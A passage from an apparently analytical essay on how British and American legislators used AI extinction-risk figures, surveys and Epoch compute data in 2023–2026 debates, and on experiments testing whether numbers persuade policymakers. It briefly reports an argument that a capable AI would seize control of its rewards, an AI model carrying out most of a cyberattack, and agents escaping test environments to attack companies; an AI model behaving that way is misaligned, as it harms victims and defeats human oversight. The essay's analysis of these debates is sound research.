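A much larger edition of the survey had been public for two years by then. In that edition, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more had fallen to 38% on the five-outcome question. On the question about control, it was 51% of 661 people, so Strasburger could have claimed a majority by citing that question from the newer survey. Even that majority would have been uncertain, because the margin of error with 661 answers is nearly four percentage points.

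None of this matters much to Strasburger's argument. He also said that unnamed reviews of expert opinion put the risk at 5% to 20%, and that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. If 1% is already too much, it makes no difference whether 48% or 52% of researchers chose 10%. The persuasion tournament's experts would support him as well, since their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3%. Only the superforecasters' 0.38% is below his 1% threshold, and it does not appear in the quotations from the debate.

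### What peers took from their briefing

The House of Lords Library (2023) prepared a briefing that members could use for their speeches in the 2023 debate. It contains many economic figures, including the number of AI companies in the UK (3,170), their AI revenue (£10.6 billion), and a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy.

The briefing offers much less evidence on extinction. It devotes several paragraphs to the March letter that called for a pause in AI development. Existential risk comes last in a list of fifteen risks from a Forbes article. The briefing cites no survey of AI researchers, no forecast of when general AI might arrive and no data from Epoch. It also omits the extinction statement of 30 May, although it covers events as late as 7 July.

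Some members followed the briefing closely in their speeches. Lord Bilimoria went through the Forbes list in almost the same order. He also told the House of Lords that, according to the consultancy PwC, 7% of British jobs were at high risk. In the briefing, 7% is PwC's estimate for the next five years, and it rises to just under 30% after twenty. Bilimoria left out the period, much as people who quoted figures about extinction left out their conditions. The summit papers similarly changed the period over which compute had grown 55-million-fold.

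St John seems to have used the briefing as well. He repeated its conclusion that the long-run effect on employment would be "broadly neutral", and its phrase about adding trillions of dollars to the global economy. When he dismissed the result of the survey of AI researchers, he said that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". The same ten words appear in the briefing, in a passage that ChatGPT wrote. The House of Lords Library had asked the chatbot to define the main forms of AI and printed the answer, clearly labelled, as a sample of what such systems produce. The peer was probably repeating the chatbot's words without realising it.

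This is some of the best evidence that peers tend to quote the figures they have at hand. They used the figures from the briefing in their speeches. The Library had left out the survey, and it came up only because one member had listened to a podcast the day before. If the briefing had included a paragraph on AI Impacts, more peers would probably have mentioned it, though St John's example suggests that some would have done so to disagree.

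Other speakers had help from people with a particular interest in the subject. Fairfax, whose speech was the most concerned with extinction, thanked a young Cambridge researcher who studied the risks of AI. Baroness Primarolo, who spoke about surveillance and working conditions, thanked an official of the Trades Union Congress. In 2026 Hunt opened the moratorium debate by thanking ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. Campaigners and specialists can choose which evidence a busy legislator sees, and readers of the published transcripts learn of their help only when the speaker acknowledges it.

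### When MPs asked for dates

British MPs had a good opportunity to hear the forecasts on 25 January 2023, nearly six months after AI Impacts published its survey. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that day's hearing, the first public session of an inquiry into the governance of AI. The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there who studied the dangers of very capable AI.

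Cohen told the committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He said that a dog trained with treats learns to do what its owner wants, unless it finds the cupboard where they are kept, whereas a bear would take the treats by force. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by rewarding the behaviour they want. Cohen argued that a system capable enough to seize control of its rewards would do so, and would then direct as much energy as possible towards keeping that control, leaving none for people.

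Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, thought the scenario was unrealistic and asked why people couldn't pull the plug. Aaron Bell compared the scenario to the worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe, and asked whether it could be a real problem within thirty years. Later he asked both witnesses where AI would be in five, ten and twenty years.

Neither witness cited a survey or prediction platform, although both are designed to answer that kind of question. Osborne called predicting the future "a mug's game", and had earlier mentioned exercises by leading forecasters only to show how hard prediction was. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take another sixty. He told the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

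Cohen argued that if superhuman AI might come early, governments should prepare for that, because they would have no second chance if they were wrong. His argument already allowed for uncertainty, so a precise median would have added little to it. A median might have made the danger seem less like science fiction to Metcalfe, or it might have given him a figure to attack.

Osborne did mention some earlier predictions, mostly to warn against trusting them. Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year for about seven years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years. By the summer, after Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, peers were citing him as an authority on human extinction. They might have questioned his forecasting ability if they had remembered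 his prediction about radiologists.

Economic forecasts received less scrutiny in the second panel. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, said that AI could add 10% to the UK's GDP by the end of 2030. She gave this as one of several statistics, without explaining how it had been calculated, and the MP questioning her moved on to the figures for adoption by industry. In the Lords, by contrast, Lord Londesborough described forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and jobs as "educated guesswork".

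### Epoch's data without Epoch's name

Several publications redrew Epoch's charts for a wide public. Our World in Data, a website that presents research on global problems, used Epoch's data on compute. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 used Epoch's list of notable systems to show that industry produced 32 of these systems in 2022, while universities produced three. In August 2023, TIME ran an article with four charts, based on Epoch's work, on why AI progress was unlikely to slow down. The Economist also used Epoch's data.

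These publications brought Epoch's data to people who would never have opened its database. But a reader who saw similar curves in Stanford's report and in TIME could reasonably have thought that separate teams had measured the same thing, when both publications had used Epoch's data. The data also had uses unrelated to extinction. Stanford's comparison was mainly evidence that a few companies had overtaken universities, which is a concern about the concentration of power.

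No one named Epoch in the Lords debate of July 2023, but two members made arguments that its data could have supported. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who had proposed the debate, said that the government's planned exascale computer would let "the entire British state" train only one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. He wanted much larger public investment.

His claim roughly agrees with Epoch's estimate. An exascale machine performs 10^18 operations a second, so GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take it 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days of uninterrupted work at full speed. In the less precise number formats that developers use for training, such a machine would run several times faster, so it might train a few such models a year. The comparison is still useful because it measures a budget against a task. Viscount Camrose, the minister, replied that the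 government had earmarked £900 million for exascale computing and AI research. The government had already announced that money in March, so the exchange produced no new funding that day.

Viscount Chandos used model size to show how fast AI was advancing. He said that OpenAI's models had grown by 1.3 billion parameters between the first GPT and GPT-2, and by 173 billion between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that Moore's law was nothing by comparison. Ratios show exponential growth more clearly than differences do. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

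Three models from one company are also weak evidence of a general trend. The six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found in a much larger sample would have supported the same point better, and it was freely available. Chandos may not have known about it, or may have expected his audience to recognise GPT more readily than a doubling time.

The Economist gave the public a lower set of numbers in July 2023, when it reported the persuasion tournament's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from both superforecasters and experts. When peers met two weeks later, those who dismissed talk of extinction as scaremongering could have cited the superforecasters, but nobody did. The sceptics cited numbers even less than the worried peers did.

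### Warnings from people with names

A rough count of the Lords debate in July 2023 shows what kinds of support its 28 speakers used, including the minister.

| What speakers mentioned | Number of speakers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, by name | 11 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 3 |
| The March call for a pause or moratorium | 2 |
| The extinction statement of 30 May, quoted | 1 |
| A survey of AI researchers | 1 |
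| AI Impacts, Epoch, Metaculus or the tournament, by name | 0 |

The table shows what speakers expected their colleagues to know about. It doesn't show that ChatGPT convinced eleven people of a danger, because many of the references to it concerned copyright, schools or jobs.

Fairfax relied on authority more than anyone else did. He quoted the extinction statement, listed the companies whose leaders had signed it, and said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought AI might become able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years. He also cited Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, who gave even odds that by 2025 neural networks would understand that they were machines and could build all but the most complex apps on their own. This was also a numerical forecast, but it came from one person, and part of it was too vague to score because people disagree about what it would mean for a network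 to understand this.

Neither percentages nor the names of prominent people settled the argument. Lord Giddens, a sociologist, called Hinton extremely distinguished but said he did not wholly agree with him. Lord Skidelsky summarised the pause letter and its famous signatories, called its proposals sensible but difficult, and added that he did not quite believe in "all those repentant Frankensteins". Lord Clement-Jones noted that over 1,000 technologists had called for a moratorium in March, and that another 1,000 had said in July that AI was a force for good.

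Speakers sometimes misquoted wording as well as statistics. Skidelsky told the House of Lords that the letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than ChatGPT, but the letter's threshold was GPT-4. ChatGPT had first run on an older, weaker model, so his version made the proposal sound more drastic than it was.

The extinction statement was harder to misrepresent than the 10% figure because it is only 22 words long and contains no condition that a speaker might leave out. Fairfax read out all of it, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. An accurate account of the 10% figure needs the number of people who answered, the wording of their question and the result for the more general question, which is hard to fit into a five-minute speech.

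Camrose had heard the survey's 10%, Fairfax's 5% and the extinction statement by the time he replied for the government. He grouped the possibility that superintelligence could endanger humanity with risks that may be "difficult to quantify and measure". He acknowledged the "stark warnings from AI pioneers", however uncertain they might be, but did not take up the probabilities. He then described policies the government had already announced, including a taskforce on large models and the autumn summit.

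Ravensdale's own argument did not depend on a specific probability either. He borrowed it from the economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that a small chance of disaster justified large spending on climate change, and he proposed treating AI the same way. The argument works only if the chance is large enough to matter, and Ravensdale gave no estimate, though a survey could have supplied one.

### Trying the technology

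Legislators could produce their own evidence by using AI products. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons session in January, began by reading three questions for the inquiry that ChatGPT had written in two seconds. His clerks suspected ChatGPT had found the inquiry's terms of reference. Viscount Colville of Culross read the Lords a paragraph ChatGPT had written about the threat to journalism, and Londesborough had tested two chatbots on his speech. In the US Senate, Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May by playing a recorded imitation of his voice reading remarks ChatGPT had written.

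A demonstration of this kind needs no methodology, and everyone in the room can judge it, so it was probably a more convincing sign of rapid progress than any doubling time. But people drew different conclusions from such demonstrations. A philosopher Skidelsky knew asked ChatGPT about moral philosophy, and a colleague gave the answer a lower second-class mark. Skidelsky concluded that the machine had passed the Turing test. Osborne told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

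A chatbot's ability to write a good essay also doesn't show whether its successors could kill anyone. People who wanted to show that they could needed a further argument, such as Cohen's about the bear, or an authority. Dario Amodei offered both at the Senate hearing on 25 July. Citing his company's tests, he warned that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps for making a biological weapon. His estimate was persuasive because he headed an AI company and was talking about its own products.

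### A committee that heard from Epoch

Baroness Stowell of Beeston used the July debate to announce an inquiry into large language models by the Lords committee she chaired. She wanted it to separate hype from reality, and was equally wary of technology companies' rosy promises and "doom-saying" about the collapse of civilisation. Epoch submitted written evidence to the inquiry.

In its February 2024 report, the committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within the next decade. Its contact with Epoch therefore did not lead it to share the fears of people who often cited Epoch's charts.

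The committee's wording has the same weakness as that of the summit papers. "Highly likely" means 80–90% on the intelligence community's yardstick, which would leave a 10–20% chance that existential risks appear within ten years. The committee presumably meant a much smaller chance.

### What speakers cited by 2026

By the time of the moratorium debate, speakers could cite incidents. In the quotations that lovkush collected, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee described a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which an Anthropic model had carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks on its own. This percentage describes a real event, but it comes from Anthropic itself. Clement-Jones said that Anthropic's chief executive admitted to understanding only 3% of how current systems work. That figure is very unlikely to be an actual measurement, although it sounds like one.

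Warnings from named people and institutions remained the main support. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the head of MI5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. Hassabis had said that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that are building the technology, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as ignorance, though sceptics might still suspect them of promoting its power.

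Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* later quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is more alarming than the survey's 10% figure because it is about the death of everyone and has a near deadline. It is also one person's opinion, whereas the survey had a sample. But a journalist can quote it accurately in one line, and readers know whom to question about it.

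Mondaq reports this alongside accounts of AI agents that had escaped from their test environment and attacked real companies, and of a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would define superintelligence by the damage it could do to the UK's security. It lacks government backing, and private members' bills rarely become law. Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine, a position that doesn't depend on any particular estimate.

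### Who paid for the numbers

In July 2023, peers readily suspected companies of financial motives. Stowell remarked how convenient it was for the "big tech bros" that so few people understood the technology. Fairfax said that those who denied the danger were defending their own commercial interests. But nobody asked who had paid for the survey that St John quoted, and they could hardly have done so, because its organiser's name had been lost somewhere between AI Impacts' website and the podcast.

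Journalists asked more about funding, but mainly about who funded the people working on policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December Politico reported on RAND's part in the executive order and its funding from Open Philanthropy. Critics feared that this network was directing policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination.

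The same grantmaker had supported Epoch, Metaculus and AI Impacts. Epoch's best defence is that it publishes its data and methods, so critics can recalculate a doubling time themselves. This is a stronger defence than Grace's reply that AI Impacts could easily find other funders, because nobody can check a survey respondent's guess about extinction that way.

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the persuasion tournament, in which the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. That figure was not alarming, and the organisers published it prominently, so it is hard to believe that the money dictated the answers. It had more influence over which questions people studied. Legislators in 2023 could find several estimates of the chance that AI would end humanity because a grantmaker worried about extinction had paid people to collect them. They might have found equally quotable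 figures on wrongful arrests or lost benefits if another funder had cared as much about those harms.

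## Experiments on whether numbers make claims more credible

To find out whether a figure changed anyone's mind, which citations can't show, researchers have to choose at random who sees it and then compare the groups. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar in most other ways, so a sizeable difference in what they later believe or do probably comes from the figure.

Several teams have run experiments like this with politicians and officials, mostly on subjects far from AI. What we can learn from them depends on what they compared. An experiment that gives some people a higher figure than others can show that the size of a number affects opinion, but not that adding a number makes a claim more credible. An experiment that compares a page of facts with a story tests two whole messages, so it can't isolate the effect of any numbers among the facts.

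### Brazilian officials and research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 local officials, almost half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. They could then buy the result of one randomly chosen study of such programmes, paying with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered about 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36. The price turned out to be zero for 80–90% of them, so most officials saw a result even if they had offered little.

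The officials then gave a new estimate. On average, it was close to this:

new estimate = 2/3 × old estimate + 1/3 × study result

For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and read about a gain of 0.1 would revise the estimate to 0.3. Individuals varied a lot. About 28% did not change their estimates, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this variation comes from rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

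Officials learned each study's location, sample size and result. They gave more weight to large studies, but not nearly as much as statistics would justify. One American study was 38 times as large as another, so under simple assumptions officials should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it only about five times as much.

The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. A presenter described the letters, showed a template and reported how much such letters had increased tax payments in earlier studies. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of the control group was using reminders. Attending the session raised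 the probability that a municipality used them by 10.3 percentage points.

This is rare evidence that research can change policy, but it is imprecise. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points. Besides supplying numbers, the session taught mayors how to write the letters, and it had the backing of an organisation they trusted and of well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues say they can't rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

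### Changing only the figure

Vivalt and Coville (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the number in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

In one part of the study, 308 respondents divided money between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research. They knew that Vivalt and Coville would pick one person's choice at random and carry it out. Everyone read the same brief description of the programmes, but some respondents saw two studies of cash transfers with estimated effects on school attendance of 1 and 4, while others saw 2 and 5. The higher figures raised the share of money for cash transfers by 7.1 percentage points. Only the evidence differed,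 so the figures must have caused the change.

Vivalt and Coville also varied the confidence intervals, which extended either 2 or 5 above and below each estimate. The wider intervals cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 points and raised the share for further research by 5.7. Widening the intervals therefore reduced support for the programme about as much as lowering its estimated effect by one.

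If readers of the British discussion paper were like these respondents, including the wide interval around Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress would have made the trend less persuasive but strengthened the paper's case for more research.

In another part of the survey, respondents gave their expectations for a programme and then saw hypothetical results that were better or worse than they had expected. They tended to give the better results more weight, although the size of this bias depended on which answers Vivalt and Coville included. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the intervals, though the evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation based on these results, a typical respondent who saw six studies then expected an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would have expected 4.1. The respondent was also too confident, with a 95% interval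 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

Officials with a bias against bad news would tend to discount a high estimate of extinction risk. But Hjort and colleagues tested for this bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it, so it may not be universal.

### Figures that people don't want to believe

Politicians may also misread a number because of what it implies. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, sent a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 responded. Some saw a table showing parent satisfaction at two fictitious schools. At one school 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the other 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school performs better because a larger share of its parents were satisfied, even though the number of satisfied parents was smaller. Other councillors saw a similar table about road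 maintenance.

When the suppliers in the table were labelled A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose the better one, and their politics made no significant difference. Other groups saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private". In those groups, 84–98% of councillors whose views the numbers supported answered correctly, compared with 38–61% of those whose views the numbers most contradicted.

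Baekgaard and colleagues kept the numbers the same and changed the labels, whereas a test of whether numbers add credibility would keep the labels and change the numbers. But their results show that people may not learn from even a simple, unambiguous figure if they dislike what it implies. Danish citizens who took the same survey showed a similar bias.

In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures, all showing the same supplier performing better. Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. Instead, the councillors' existing views mattered more when they saw five rows than when they saw one. This difference was statistically significant only when the private supplier performed better, and it did not appear among citizens, so it is weak evidence that extra data increases the bias. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a second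 or third survey would have persuaded a politician who disliked the first.

People can also read a number correctly and still dismiss it. Christensen and Moynihan note that politicians sometimes play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they prefer. In the House of Lords, Lord St John responded similarly to the 10% figure.

Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials favoured evidence for what they already believed. One reason may be that early childhood programmes divided those officials less than outsourcing divides Danish councillors. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States "appeared bipartisan". Party loyalty may therefore have distorted American politicians' reading of AI figures in 2023 less than it distorted Danish councillors' reading of school data.

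Other prior beliefs could still have mattered. In an experiment summarised in The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, participants were given new estimates of how much average temperatures would rise. People who firmly believed in man-made climate change and wanted an international agreement responded far more to unexpected bad news than to unexpected good news. Others did the opposite. These estimates were about the future, as AI forecasts are, and if people treat both in the same way, the 2022 ESPAI would mainly have alarmed people who were already worried, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would mainly have reassured sceptics. That would fit the persuasion tournament, in which neither side moved the other much.

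### Expert information and stories about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each email contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank. Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

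These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the background email, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. Engagement also doesn't necessarily mean belief, since a legislator may follow up on a message because she doubts it. The experiment compared different kinds of message, so it can't show what a figure would add to an argument about AI risk.

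Even so, the result weakens the argument that expert evidence gets attention nothing else can. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a blog post about the study, advises both sides of the AI debate not to underestimate stories. It also reports that ethical harm engaged legislators, whatever their party, as much as economic competitiveness did.

Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. They found more engagement in states with less experience with AI policy. By the summer of 2023 most legislators had heard a lot about AI, which could have made them more interested in expert information or less in need of it.

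Stories had a much larger advantage in a climate experiment with about 6,000 people, reported in *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023). Information about the Inflation Reduction Act, a major US climate law, strengthened participants' belief that government responds to citizens, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. A short fictional story about climate advocacy strengthened it by 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to the 69th. The story also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19%, while the information alone had no effect on advocacy.

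Page and colleagues' result raises the possibility that much of the New York Times essay's persuasive effect came from its plane analogy rather than from the survey figure the analogy illustrated. However, their study did not test statistics.

Two studies from 2026 examined opinions about AI risk more directly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* surveyed people before and after they read a packet of material on AI. One group received a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks. Any change in that group's views could have come from the packet's arguments, examples or figures.

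*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Comparing one audience's views before and after a talk can't separate the effect of a number from that of the speaker or the discussion. People who attend a talk on existential risk may also be unusually open to the subject. But the survey separately measured perceived risk, confidence and the priority people gave the problem, and a study of legislators should do the same.

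### Which experiments isolate the number

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What this shows about numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | The study result, with its location and sample size | Officials move part of the way towards a figure |
| Hjort and colleagues, tax letters | An invitation to a whole session | The effect of the figures can't be separated from that of the advice |
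| Vivalt and Coville, allocation | The size of the estimates and the width of the intervals | A higher figure attracts more money, and a wider interval attracts less |
| Baekgaard and colleagues, schools and roads | Political labels on the same figures | Prior views affect how politicians read a figure |
| Schiff and Schiff | A story, expert information or background | Expert information attracts attention, but so do stories |

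The allocation experiment best isolates the effect of the numbers, because it varied the estimates and intervals but kept the programme descriptions the same. But all its respondents saw some figures. None of these experiments gave two groups the same claim and added a number for only one group.

### Why the results may not apply to 2023

A study of a school programme measures what happened to its pupils, whereas participants in the ESPAI and the persuasion tournament were guessing about an event that has never happened. An official might reasonably move their own estimate a third of the way towards a measured result and ignore a guess, or might not notice the difference between the two.

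Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 1% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI and reacts to a survey as the average Brazilian official reacted to a study. Hearing the 2022 ESPAI's median of 5% would raise her estimate to about 2.3%, while hearing the mean of 14% would raise it to about 5.3%. The 3-point difference between those results is larger than the 1.3-point increase from hearing the median.

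Scott Alexander lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25% in response to the tournament. If he was moving towards the experts' median of 3%, he gave it a weight of between about 27% and 43%. Legislators may react differently, since most don't follow forecasting as closely as he does.

Sample size could mislead officials more in this case than in Brazil. A larger trial gives a more precise estimate of what a programme does, while a larger survey of AI researchers gives a more precise estimate only of what researchers think. If they know little about the risk, asking thousands more of them won't make the survey a better guide to it. Officials who have learned to trust large studies might wrongly treat the 2023 ESPAI's 2,778 respondents as a reason to trust its estimates of the risk.

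The experiments also left out most of what happens in politics. In Brazil, officials gave their estimates privately on a tablet, minutes after reading a result. Vivalt and Coville recruited many of their respondents at workshops on evaluating programmes, where people are likely to care about evidence. The Danish councillors knew that their figures were fictitious. None of the experiments included lobbyists offering a competing figure or a party leader who expected a particular vote, whereas politicians in 2023 could hear from campaigners, AI companies and sceptics.

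The Brazilian mayors had an easier decision too. They already wanted more tax revenue, and the letters were cheap and uncontroversial. Restricting AI development could cost companies a lot of money and has benefits that are hard to observe. A legislator may accept a figure about AI risk and still have no obvious policy to adopt.

### The missing test

A better experiment would give legislators or their staff the same argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and randomly vary the evidence that follows it. Five versions would be enough to separate most of the explanations:

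| Version | What follows the argument |
|---|---|
| Argument alone | A neutral passage of the same length |
| Words | Many AI researchers think such a catastrophe is possible |
| Survey | The median AI researcher puts the chance at 5% |
| Forecast | Tournament experts put extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38% |
| Trend | The compute used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year |

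The version in words is important because a survey figure shows both that researchers are worried and how worried they are. If the words persuaded people as well as the percentage did, the researchers' authority would explain the effect. Experimenters would have to ask legislators about the speed of progress and its danger separately, because the trend might change their views on only one.

They should also ask each legislator how credible she finds the argument and what probability she would give, then record whether she takes any action, such as requesting a briefing or sponsoring a bill. The questions should use both percentages and odds, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the choice between them greatly changed the public's answers about extinction. Some participants could also read a rebuttal based on the survey's low response rate, to make the test more like a real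 debate.

Such an experiment is feasible. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. According to the same discussion, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so if a legislator who has seen the survey figure tells someone in the group that hasn't, the difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole committees or legislatures to one version.

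There may not be enough legislators to detect a small effect. Suppose 10% of offices respond to the argument alone, and adding a figure raises this by 28%, to 12.8%. This is the relative increase that Schiff and Schiff found for expert information. Researchers would need about 2,000 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would take 10,000 offices, more than Schiff and Schiff emailed across the United States. A change in belief of 0.2 standard deviations would be easier to detect, with about 400 people in each group, but five groups would still need 2,000 completed surveys, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. It would help to include legislative staff, who often write the briefings that legislators rely on.

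The experiment also can't be run on legislators as they were in early 2023. Many of today's legislators have already heard some of these figures, and nearly all have had years to form opinions about AI, so they may respond less to a survey than someone hearing for the first time that AI researchers worried about extinction.
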